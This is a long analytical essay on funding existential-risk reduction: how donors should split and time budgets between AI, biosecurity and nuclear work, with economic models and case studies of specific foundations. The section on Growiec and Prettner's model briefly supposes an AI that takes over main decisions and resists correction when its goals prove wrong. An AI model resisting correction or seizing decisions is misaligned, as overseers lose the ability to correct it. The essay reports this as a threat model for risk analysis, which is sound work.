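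A funder who thinks the new estimate is as likely to be wrong as right should therefore move the budget only part of the way toward what that estimate implies. The expected risk for A is then 20%, halfway between 10% and 30%, and the best budgets are about $567 million, $85 million and $3 million. Fixed budgets are easiest to defend when estimates swing widely from year to year, because hiring and dismissing staff each time would make moving money more expensive. They waste money if the funder leaves them unchanged after strong new evidence.

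The same problem arises when other donors enter a field, because a funder with a fixed budget for that field keeps making increasingly weak grants there. The funder can still limit sudden swings in spending by setting upper and lower limits for each cause, or by leaving part of the total unassigned until it has compared the last grants made under each budget.

### What society should pay

Economists have asked how much a whole society should be willing to spend on reducing existential risk, rather than how a foundation should divide the money it has. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think catastrophic AI risk over the next decade or two is at least that large.

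US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year of GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the payment would be about 5% of GDP a year. This calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

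Willingness to pay isn't enough to set a budget, because the money may not remove the risk. Jones adds its effectiveness:

> mitigation spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is 1.8%. This effectiveness equals the tractability assumed for causes A, B and C.

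In the full model, spending can remove only part of the risk. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The catastrophe would come after ten years, if at all. On these assumptions, Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. The average across many random combinations of inputs is over 8%, though spending isn't worthwhile in some combinations, mostly those with a low risk and ineffective measures. In the abstract of the book chapter version, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

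The high percentages are hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life but would cost about $85,000. The March 2025 draft appears to compare the cost of ten years' spending with a benefit measured in single years of consumption, which would make spending look ten times as worthwhile as it is. After adjusting for this, the baseline risk of 1% would justify no spending, a 5% risk would justify 8.3% of GDP, and a 10% risk, Ord's estimate for AI, would justify 15.8%. The case for very large public spending therefore depends much more on a high risk estimate, or on finding effective measures, than the headline figures suggest.

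In this model, once spending is worthwhile, a higher risk raises the ideal budget almost in proportion. New money from philanthropists counts towards the total. AI safety nonprofits may receive roughly $1.6 billion in 2026, which is less than 0.01% of US GDP, so even a tenfold increase would hardly reduce a shortfall measured in whole percentage points.

### How much risk society should accept for faster growth

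Growiec and Prettner also ask whether society should build a dangerous technology in the first place. Their *The Economics of p(doom)* considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It breaks the probability of catastrophe into four steps:

- whether such AI arrives;
- whether it takes over the main decisions;
- whether its goals conflict with human welfare from the start;
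- whether, if they don't, it would resist correction when its goals later prove wrong.

Catastrophe follows if the AI arrives, takes over and fails either of the last two tests. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe is about 19%. Two people can reach the same total from different estimates for each step, and so disagree about what to fund. Someone who expects a takeover but thinks good goals are likely may favour work on keeping AI correctable, while someone who fears bad goals may favour alignment research.

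The model compares a safe economy that grows 1.75% a year with an AI economy that grows much faster but carries a risk of extinction. A hypothetical planner chooses between them for everyone. The choice depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The table assumes 30% annual growth with AI and a 3% discount rate.

| θ | Highest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept |
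|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

When θ is above one, even unlimited wealth adds only a finite amount of welfare, so people who are already comfortable have little to gain from the gamble. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, in line with many empirical estimates.

The acceptable risk depends nearly as much on how far current consumption exceeds the level at which life would be worth nothing in the model. The figures imply a ratio of about 47,000. At θ = 1.5, this puts people today within half a per cent of the highest possible welfare before AI adds anything. If the ratio were only 100, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 6%, so the 0.28% figure is a poor guide to a safety standard.

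*The Economics of p(doom)* also calculates what society would pay to remove the risk entirely if AI is coming anyway. With θ at 1, society would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. It would give up about 25% to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later. These results are less sensitive to assumptions. If people consumed 100 times the level at which life is worth nothing, the 87.5% would fall only to about 77%.

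Growiec and Prettner conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety. But the payments in their analysis are for a guaranteed result, which nobody offers. A homeowner might pay $20,000 to be rid of damp but still refuse to hire a builder whose methods don't work. Without an estimate of what the next billion dollars would achieve, these payments can only set an upper limit on spending.

The payment is also a poor tool for ranking large risks. Tripling the risk from 10% to 30% raises the payment only from 87.5% to 99.8% of consumption, because it can't exceed 100%. New funding doesn't change the payment unless it has already reduced the risk.

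### Why a field can be full for donors and underfunded for society

A philanthropist and a government can agree on every estimate about a field and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it needs more money. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering everyone's risk of death by one basis point is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the US population. The 2021 forum post that tried to price existential risk gave $100 million as an acceptable price for a one-basis-point reduction. A project at $10 billion per basis point would therefore cost 100 times what a donor using that figure would pay, but only 1/34 of the US government's limit.

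The donor's bar is stricter than a government's because the donor has much less money and excellent alternatives. If a global health charity can save a life for about $5,000, paying $10 million to save one elsewhere would waste most of the gift. Governments rarely make that comparison, and mostly weigh a safety measure against private consumption or other public services for their own citizens.

A rough calculation shows how far society's ideal budget could exceed the donors'. The LessWrong estimate is that AI safety nonprofits, with annual funding of $1.6 billion, remove 15 basis points of takeover risk per billion dollars. If a takeover would kill everyone, the US government should keep spending until the rate fell to one basis point per $340 billion, which is about 5,100 times less risk reduction per dollar. Under logarithmic returns, spending would reach that point at about $8 trillion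 a year. If returns diminished much faster, with η at 2, it would do so at $114 billion a year. Neither figure is a realistic budget, because the estimate comes from one person and the calculation extends it far beyond present spending. But returns would have to diminish extremely fast for society's ideal budget to be close to the donors'.

Nonprofits couldn't absorb very large sums. Governments can use money and legal powers in ways donors can't, such as requiring safety tests, inspecting data centres, stockpiling protective equipment or paying companies to delay a dangerous product. Some of these measures cost little public money but reduce private income, as pandemic restrictions did. Even when research groups have little use for another grant, a donor may therefore get good value from funding work that helps a government choose and carry out such measures.

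## How expected future funding changes what to do now

Donors have to choose when to give as well as which cause to support, and the best time depends on what other people will give later. Many good projects that miss out on funding this year will get it from someone else in a year or two. Funding one of them now makes it happen sooner and frees the later donor's money for something else. If money is plentiful by then, the freed money will do little good, and most of the benefit will come from having the results sooner.

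Early money can do much more if it helps a field use later money well. Suppose spending $1 million on training managers lets later donors remove 15 basis points of risk per billion dollars instead of 10. If those donors spend $10 million, the training removes an extra 0.05 basis points. Spending the $1 million directly would remove only 0.015, even at the higher rate. If the later donors never appear, most of the gain disappears because the managers have no extra money to spend.

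### Risks that might arrive early

People usually don't know when they will have to face a risk. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that this uncertainty favours work aimed at early dates. If a risk arrives early, people will have had less time to work on it and will have done less in total. Under logarithmic returns, each extra unit of work then adds more to the chance of success.

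In the following illustration, advanced AI arrives in either 5 or 20 years, and the safety problem is equally hard in both cases.

| | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Total safety spending by then | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Relative value of the next dollar (probability ÷ billions spent) | 0.04 | 0.016 |

Work aimed at the early date does 2.5 times as much good per dollar as work aimed at the late date, although the early date is only a quarter as likely. It does more good as long as the probability of early arrival is above 9%. This result depends on how steeply returns diminish, and at η = 0.5 work aimed at the late date does about 1.3 times as much good as work aimed at the early date. The example also assumes that survival is worth the same in both cases. If it were worth 30% to 50% more in the late case, as Forethought estimates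 for arrival in 2035 compared with 2027, the 2.5 would fall to between 1.7 and 1.9.

Cotton-Barratt's own comparison adds a term for nearsightedness, meaning that people can see more clearly what will be useful soon than what will be useful in decades:

> value of early work ÷ value of late work = [p(early) ÷ p(late)] × [n(early) ÷ n(late)] × [r(late) ÷ r(early)]

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant present work will be, and r is all the work people will do before they need a solution. "Early" meant human-level AI within 20 years of 2015, and "late" meant the 50 years after that. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute.

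| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work before the deadline, late to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done by 2015, late to early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians makes early work about 3.3 times as valuable as late work. But this calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, in which a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger as it grows. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable as early work.

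He thought the truth lay somewhere between these results and concluded only weakly in favour of more work on early scenarios. That caution is reasonable, since combining the lowest estimates for the first three terms gives a ratio of 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. The early window also closes in 2035. Someone who now thinks the early and late windows are equally likely would raise the first term from 0.22 to 1 and get ratios of 15 and 3 instead of 3.3 and 0.66. But the other estimates describe the field in 2015, when it was tiny, and would also need revising.

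Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for early scenarios because they dislike looking foolish. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will probably seem to have wasted their time. But a field that sounds too certain of an early date could lose credibility when the date passes, and then struggle to draw attention to the more likely scenario, in which AI arrives late.

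### Kaufman's case for giving early

By late 2025 many people expected Anthropic's staff and founders to become large donors. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics early, argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that other donors should give more before that money arrived. He usually gives away half his income and was considering giving some of his savings as well.

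He imagined having $200,000 for a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. If he splits his gift evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If he gives everything now, it gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. Moving $100,000 forward raises this year's budget by 9% and lowers next year's by 1%. If returns are logarithmic in each year's budget, that $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as next. If returns diminish more slowly, with η = 0.5, it does about three times as much.

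The advantage of giving early is smaller if returns depend on cumulative spending, because the charity has spent the same total by the end of the second year either way. But Kaufman's experience suggested that giving early also helps because programmes take time to scale up, so an organisation that grows this year will be better able to use larger sums next year. He regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

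Some readers doubted that the money would come. One guessed that Anthropic had a 30% chance of going public by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of never doing so, but a prediction market that Kaufman cited had a median date of June 2027. Even if the company did go public, its shareholders might keep most of their wealth. One reader expected "moderate-heavy disappointment" because few people under 40 who suddenly become rich give away millions, even if they meant to.

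Giving now can be better even if these doubts make funding growth unlikely. Suppose next year's donations from others will be either $10 million or the same $1 million as this year, and that saved money earns nothing. With logarithmic returns, giving the whole $200,000 now is better than splitting it evenly between the two years if the chance of the larger sum is above about 10%.

That chance differs greatly between causes, because the new donors have their own aims. A reader pointed out that research into how AI models work internally was likely to receive a surge of money, while campaigns to pause AI development were not. Supporters of such campaigns therefore have little reason to hurry because of Anthropic's money. Readers also noted that much of the pledged stock can go only to charities that US law bars from backing candidates. US law also limits how much one person can give to a candidate,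 so new wealthy donors would crowd out small political donations less than they would crowd out gifts to research groups.

Another reader asked how closely charities' returns follow a logarithmic curve. Kaufman replied that his argument depended mainly on projects doing better with smooth funding than with a sudden jump, and less on the exact curve. But smoothing is only worthwhile if returns diminish within each year, so η still matters. A different objection was that large funders could also foresee the growth in funding. If they had already moved money from rich years to poor ones, the next dollar would do about equal good in each, and a small donor would gain little by hurrying. Coefficient, at least, has acted this way, raising its commitment to GiveWell because it expected more money later. In AI safety, grantmakers say they are too few to assess all the projects worth funding now.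 If so, large funders can only partly make this adjustment there.

### Patient philanthropy

The case for waiting to give starts with compound interest. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do more good* gives the example of $1,000 invested at 5% a year, which grows to more than $125,000 in a century and about $17 million in two centuries. Investors earn such returns partly because most people prefer to have money soon and must be paid to wait. A philanthropist who cares equally about people at all times can collect that payment without minding the delay.

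Other donors strengthen the case for investing now and spending later. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) finds that when other funders are less patient, a patient funder often does best to invest everything, unless it is rich enough to influence when the others spend. The impatient funders pay for today's projects anyway, so a patient funder who spent now would mostly displace their money. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) similarly finds that in many circumstances patient funders spend nothing for long periods.

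A standard formula from economics, which *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies to giving, shows what drives the answer. For a funder who acts alone,

> share of the fund to spend each year = (r × η − r + δ) ÷ η

where r is the investment return and δ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later spending loses value to the funder. A funder may discount later spending because a catastrophe, theft or a change of trustees could make the money useless. The table assumes an investment return of 5%.

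| η | Share to spend each year if δ is 1% | If δ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Waiting another year is always better | 15% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 3% | 7.5% |

With logarithmic returns, the share of the fund to spend each year equals δ, whatever the investment return. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the money will come too late should therefore spend about 10% of the fund a year. Patience suits people who expect the world to stay much as it is for a long time much better than it suits those who fear an early catastrophe.

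In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it at 7% a year. They and their descendants would have as much in 2126 as if a foundation had invested the money for them. If they would rather spend it sooner, a foundation that makes them wait overrides their choice. This objection is weaker for existential risk, because future generations can't pay anyone today to protect them.

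### Saving for the intelligence explosion

In Forethought's mid-2026 paper *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue for waiting years rather than centuries before giving. They suggest that a philanthropist who takes advanced AI seriously might make 10 to 100 times their money by investing in it, because markets seem not to have priced in its effects. They think most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, not before it.

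Their other main reason is that the uses of money will change. Organisations now grow slowly because they have to find and train staff. If AI systems could do the same work, a funder could hire thousands of them at once to work on defences against engineered diseases, on computer security or on understanding AI models. For a time, people who adapt quickly may also be able to buy things cheaply, before large institutions adjust their prices. But MacAskill worries that using philanthropic money well may require learning from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour would speed up.

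*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away about 5% of their philanthropic budget before 2030. Carol N, writing for the charitable funding platform Manifund, thinks 30% to 50% would be better, mainly because other donors also own AI shares.

In a deliberately simple example, someone with $1 billion could supply half of all giving this year. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are expected to give will also have grown tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. If marginal value falls with annual funding and the opportunities stay the same, waiting does more good only when

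> growth of the investment > (later funding ÷ present funding)^η

Carol N's figures imply that funding from others grows a thousandfold, from $1 billion to $1 trillion, so a tenfold investment return justifies waiting only if η is below one third. These figures are probably too high for existential risk. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimates that the AI boom could lead to $50 billion to $100 billion a year in giving across all causes. If funding for a field and the donor's investment both grew tenfold, waiting would do as much good as giving now under logarithmic returns (η = 1) and 3.2 times as much at η = 0.5.

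The LessWrong guesses about AI safety imply that at least the next dollar would do more good if donors gave it to nonprofits now than if they invested it and later spent it on computing power.

Commenters on Manifund's copy of the reply doubted the assumed returns. One wrote that if outsized returns were so easy, everyone who could get them should start a rival to Jane Street, a highly profitable trading firm. The response was that AI shares had beaten the wider market by a large margin in the previous couple of years. The first commenter owned such shares but objected to treating their future gains as known. Prices can also fall quickly. *Most donors get risk wrong* notes that chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value in July 2026.

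Carol N also thinks it dangerous to hold back money until AI systems can run a foundation, because people may have little influence left by then. The blogger thezvi, whom a reader quoted in the discussion, went further and thought saved money would arrive either after humanity had lost or once it was winning and already had plenty of money. Carol N traced part of this disagreement to MacAskill's view that improving the future matters more than preventing extinction. People who hold this view may find it easier to see how to help once the intelligence explosion has begun.

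Both sides favour early grants that will let donors give faster and better at the critical time. MacAskill accepts that such grants often look best of all. Carol N replies that most ordinary grants have this effect, because they start organisations, give funders practice and produce results funders can evaluate.

MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because someone with $10,000 can spend it all on excellent projects today, while someone with $10 billion would also have to fund far worse ones. Trammell (2020) concludes the opposite for patient funders, who gain more from investing when they provide a smaller share of total funding. The conclusions differ because other donors in Trammell's model fund today's projects anyway, whereas small donors in AI safety can often find good projects that larger funders have missed or haven't had time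 to assess.

### A model of how fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates how quickly funders should spend money set aside for AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, a single funder controls all the money. Each year, the funder chooses how much to spend on research and how much to spend on influence over the people who build AI, and keeps the rest invested. The chance of success when AGI arrives rises slowly with research and influence at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

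The main inputs were as follows.

- The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows 20% a year at first and 8.5% a year eventually.
- Doubling a year's spending produces 1.23 times as much new research or 1.15 times as much new influence. In the terms used here, η is 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence.
- Research loses about 3% of its value each year. Influence loses half its value in under three years.
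- Success loses 2% of its value for each year it comes later, to allow for other catastrophes.

The table shows the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures for hard problems vary slightly within the text, so the last row shows ranges.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
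| Hard | 35% | 6% to 8% | 5% to 9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. At medium difficulty, the best schedule scored 39% higher than spending a constant 4% a year if the median arrival date for AGI was 2030, but only 12% higher if it was 2050. Misjudging how fast to spend therefore does much more harm when AGI arrives early. Compared with easier problems, hard problems require the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is distant, probably because a funder with more time can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

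These results are rough. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". When he later replaced most of his single guesses with ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with early AGI. In the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader thought 2% a year was far too high an allowance for catastrophes unrelated to AI. A lower allowance would favour slower spending.

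A larger weakness is that the model leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest flaw, and treats funding growth as steady interest on existing capital instead of the arrival of new donors. They published the model in October 2022, a few weeks before FTX collapsed. They had derived the $4 billion from $32 billion, more than half of which was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, so funders who followed the schedule would have planned around money that soon vanished.

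In the model, a richer funder should spend a larger share of its money. With ten times the starting money, the best spending rate was much higher, and the score about doubled. If about $105 billion of Anthropic's shares eventually goes to AI safety, the $1.6 billion that nonprofits may receive in 2026 is 1.5% of that total. Spending 5% would mean more than $5 billion a year. But not all the shares are available yet, and the field may be unable to use that much money well, so the low rate is only weak evidence that donors are too cautious.

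### Short forecasts and slow projects

When people expect advanced AI sooner, projects that take years to produce results become less valuable. A slow project may still be worthwhile if it eventually achieves more, so a funder has to weigh the extra benefit against the chance that the project finishes too late.

A hypothetical quick project produces results after one year, and a slow one produces twice as much after six years. Either project is useless if AI arrives before its results.

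| Chance each year that AI arrives | Median wait | Chance the quick project is in time | Chance the slow project is in time | Value of slow project ÷ quick project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 95% | 74% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 80% | 26% | 0.66 |

The two projects are equally good when the yearly chance is about 13%. A funder who moves from the first row to the second should switch projects even if their estimate of the risk from AI hasn't changed.

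Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that outreach to school and university students is much less useful if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if this happens by 2035. The same is true of building an AI safety field in China and of supporting junior politicians, who need years to reach influential posts. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are worth most if AI comes soon. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that candidates form their positions before elections, so money that arrives in 2028 can't replace money missing from the 2026 campaign.

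Slow research may keep more of its value than the table implies. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to AI systems able to continue it. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the systems' judgement about what to study. Handing over an agenda would help only if the AI is trustworthy enough to do the research and people have time to use the results.

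A commenter on *Broad timelines* expects most work aimed at early AI arrival to remain useful if AI comes later, and thinks that work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This gives a funder who is unsure of the date some reason to lean towards quick projects. The commenter's view is less convincing for campaigns that stake their credibility on a date, as Cotton-Barratt warned.

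If advanced AI arrives early and either solves other problems or destroys humanity, work on those problems will also have less time to help. For example, two biosecurity programmes might each lower the yearly risk of a pandemic once they start working, one after 3 years and the other after 10. If AI makes both irrelevant in 20 years, they have 17 and 10 useful years. If it does so in 8 years, the faster programme has 5 useful years and the slower one has none.

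But even if AI could design solutions to these problems, it may not solve them quickly, because people would still have to build factories, change laws and agree on treaties. The danger may also be greatest just before AI becomes capable of removing it. Forethought suggests that early AI systems could raise the yearly risk of engineered pandemics, and that great powers might be more likely to fight as they compete for the lead. Protection that works during those years would then be worth more than before.

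A reader of Carol N's post made this argument for resilience to nuclear war and pandemics. The preparations the reader had in mind, including growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories, take years, so a funder who expects the early 2030s to be the most dangerous period would have to pay for them now.

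## How funders and advisers have changed their priorities

A funder who followed the three-factor formula would lower a field's priority as other funding for it grew and raise it as the field's risk grew. Since 2020, several large funders and one influential adviser have changed their priorities. Some of their decisions fit the formula, but others had more to do with deadlines, staff changes or limits on what a donor can fund.

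### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping the arrival of AGI go well. AI remained its top-ranked problem, as it had been since 2016, but the organisation would now do less about other problems. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would publish on other subjects only if they met a much higher standard. It would keep existing articles online and still include biosecurity in its focus where AI added to the danger.

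80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards AGI mainly because of timing. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, called it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, and the organisation saw a chance to influence the outcome before laws and norms became fixed. In early 2026 it kept the strategy but changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030.

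Neglect doesn't explain 80,000 Hours' shift toward AI risk well. The organization described the work on AI risk so far as fairly limited, but by McAleese's estimates the number of people in the field had nearly tripled since 2022. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that its withdrawal from other causes would leave them more neglected, and invited others to start careers services for biosecurity and nuclear security.

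Specialisation explains more of the change in priorities. 80,000 Hours said it lacked the staff to cover AI safety well, and researchers who concentrate on one subject may learn enough to give much better advice. But a specialist adviser is less likely to notice when another risk deserves more attention, and the organisation could lose credibility if AI progress stalls.

### When money arrives faster than people

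An adviser directs people, not money, and people can become more valuable when a field receives more money. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, sketches the good that the effective altruism movement does as

> V = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is money, L is labour, A represents culture and knowledge, and α sets how much the result depends on money. He thinks α is below 0.5 for existential risk because the work depends more on people. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.4 and that a field's money triples while its workforce grows by 30%.

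| Returns to the field as a whole | Value of another worker, compared with before | Value of another dollar, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.4 times | 0.6 times |
| Logarithmic | 0.77 times | 0.33 times |

In both rows, a worker becomes 2.3 times as valuable relative to a dollar, so donors could have reason to leave a field while advisers have reason to keep sending people there. But under logarithmic returns, another worker still does less good than before, so the adviser's case for AI also weakens, though more slowly than the donor's. The formula also treats all workers alike, whereas AI safety funders say they are mainly short of founders and experienced managers.

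### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund directs money, so a shortage of people can't justify its choices in the same way. In 2025 it allocated about $34 million to 89 organisations. About 86% went to AI, 7% to biosecurity and less than 1% to other global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war. The rest went to other causes, such as forecasting and longevity. Some groups work in more than one area, so the true share for AI could be between 82% and 89%.

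In earlier rounds, nuclear war, general disaster resilience and research on priorities seem to have received larger shares, and AI apparently got less than half. That comparison is only an impression, because nobody appears to have sorted the earlier grants as carefully. Part of the shift also came from the applicants, since several past grantees had moved into AI. A fund that kept supporting the same organisations would therefore have given a rising share to AI even if its priorities had not changed.

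Concentrating heavily on AI can still be consistent with diminishing returns. The main funders published $550 million of AI safety grants for 2025. At that level, the earlier rough comparison based on Ord's estimates implies that the next dollar did about seven times as much good in AI as in nuclear work. The fund was too small to close that gap. At the $1.6 billion expected for 2026, the advantage falls to 2.5 times, so the 2025 choice is a poor guide for 2026.

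The fund has since widened its scope. According to *Open Thread 428*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the fund's main round would probably stay with AI, but it was trying separate rounds for animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement. Animal welfare isn't an existential risk, so the fund more likely included it out of interest in other kinds of good than because estimates of danger had changed.

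### MacArthur leaves nuclear work

By contrast, the MacArthur Foundation left the small field of nuclear risk shortly before the danger appeared to rise. Its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* puts its nuclear grants from 2015 to 2020 at just over $100 million. The foundation decided to stop at the end of 2020, after a final $30 million in grants.

The foundation's stated reason for leaving the nuclear field was tractability. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it saw no "line of sight" to its goals within the programme's deadline. The programme had aimed to reduce the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 had set it back. Outside evaluators doubted that this strategy would succeed, but they didn't assess the whole nuclear field. The programme's poor prospects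 were a reason to try other nuclear projects, but not necessarily to leave the field. The foundation also had a new president and had lost its lead nuclear officer, so by mid-2020 few people there were likely to argue for staying.

Neither crowding nor a lower estimate of the risk explains why the MacArthur Foundation ended its nuclear programme. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine after the foundation had decided to leave but about four months before it made its last grants, and the foundation kept to its plan. A final evaluation for the foundation said the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment", with global risks heightened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals lapsed in February 2026, although Vladimir Putin had offered a one-year extension the previous September, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 48*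 reported.

### How large the nuclear gap was

The loss was probably smaller than the often-quoted 45% of the field's funding. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimates from a database of grants that private donors gave nuclear work about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expected to give around $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of about $5 million. If returns to funding are logarithmic, a 45% loss would raise the value of the next dollar much more than a $5 million loss would.

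| Assumption | Rise in marginal value |
|---|---|
| MacArthur supplied 45% and nobody replaced it | 1.8 times |
| MacArthur supplied $15 million of $47 million and nobody replaced it | 1.5 times |
| The same, but Longview added $10 million | 1.1 times |

Toma argued that the totals understate the damage. MacArthur made large, flexible, multiyear grants, and some of the groups it supported had few other major donors. If those groups closed, experts might leave the field for good, and new money couldn't quickly replace them. Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* similarly accepts that media accounts exaggerated the shortfall but argues that a donor who steps in during one can reshape the field. Toma and Founders Pledge both have an interest in attracting donors. Toma had long worked in peace and security philanthropy, and her report had support from the Patient Philanthropy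 Fund, which Founders Pledge offers to its donors.

More money came in April 2025 with the launch of a joint fund of up to $10.2 million, described in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). Carnegie promised up to $4 million over two years, and the other members were Founders Pledge, Longview, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) connected the launch to China's growing arsenal and to debates about nuclear weapons in countries such as Poland and South Korea. In this case donors did respond to a rising risk and a loss of funding, though more than four years after MacArthur's decision. The fund provides about $5 million a year, which matches the gap Toma expected. But Carnegie and Longview already gave to nuclear work,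 so some of the money may not be additional.

The consortium's first round drew nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the consortium awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the more than $68 million in promising proposals. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, one award gave the Atlantic Council $680,000 for work on deterrence and managing escalation. The unfunded proposals suggest that nuclear groups, unlike much of AI safety, could spend more money immediately, but they don't show how much the rejected projects would have reduced the risk.

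Coefficient chose not to fill the gap. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, written around the start of 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours explained that Coefficient considered nuclear security less cost-effective on average than AI. That judgement needs another look, because Coefficient has since increased its annual AI commitments about sixfold from their 2024 level. If returns are logarithmic, sixfold growth across the whole field would cut AI's advantage to a sixth of what it was, and any rise in nuclear risk would reduce it further.

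### Biosecurity grows in step with AI

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity funding has grown quickly too. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published soon after August 2026, gives these totals. The AI figures cover technical safety, security and work to build the field.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected for the year |
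| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| AI ÷ biosecurity | 5.6 | 5.4 | roughly 5 to 7, depending on the final totals |

Coefficient's biosecurity funding grew at least fivefold and its AI funding about sixfold, so its priorities didn't shift much between the two. If returns are logarithmic, a funder should expand both areas like this when its budget grows and its view of the relative risks stays the same.

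Coefficient's stated reasons also apply to both fields. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, its spring 2026 call for applications, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. The biosecurity team was particularly interested in protective equipment, clean air and measures against AI-assisted attacks. Coefficient also expects many new donors and, like Kaufman, argues that money this year is worth more to organisations than money in two years. Its spending on global health and farm animal welfare is growing as well, which suggests that the expansion is due partly to expected funding and only partly to fear of engineered pandemics.

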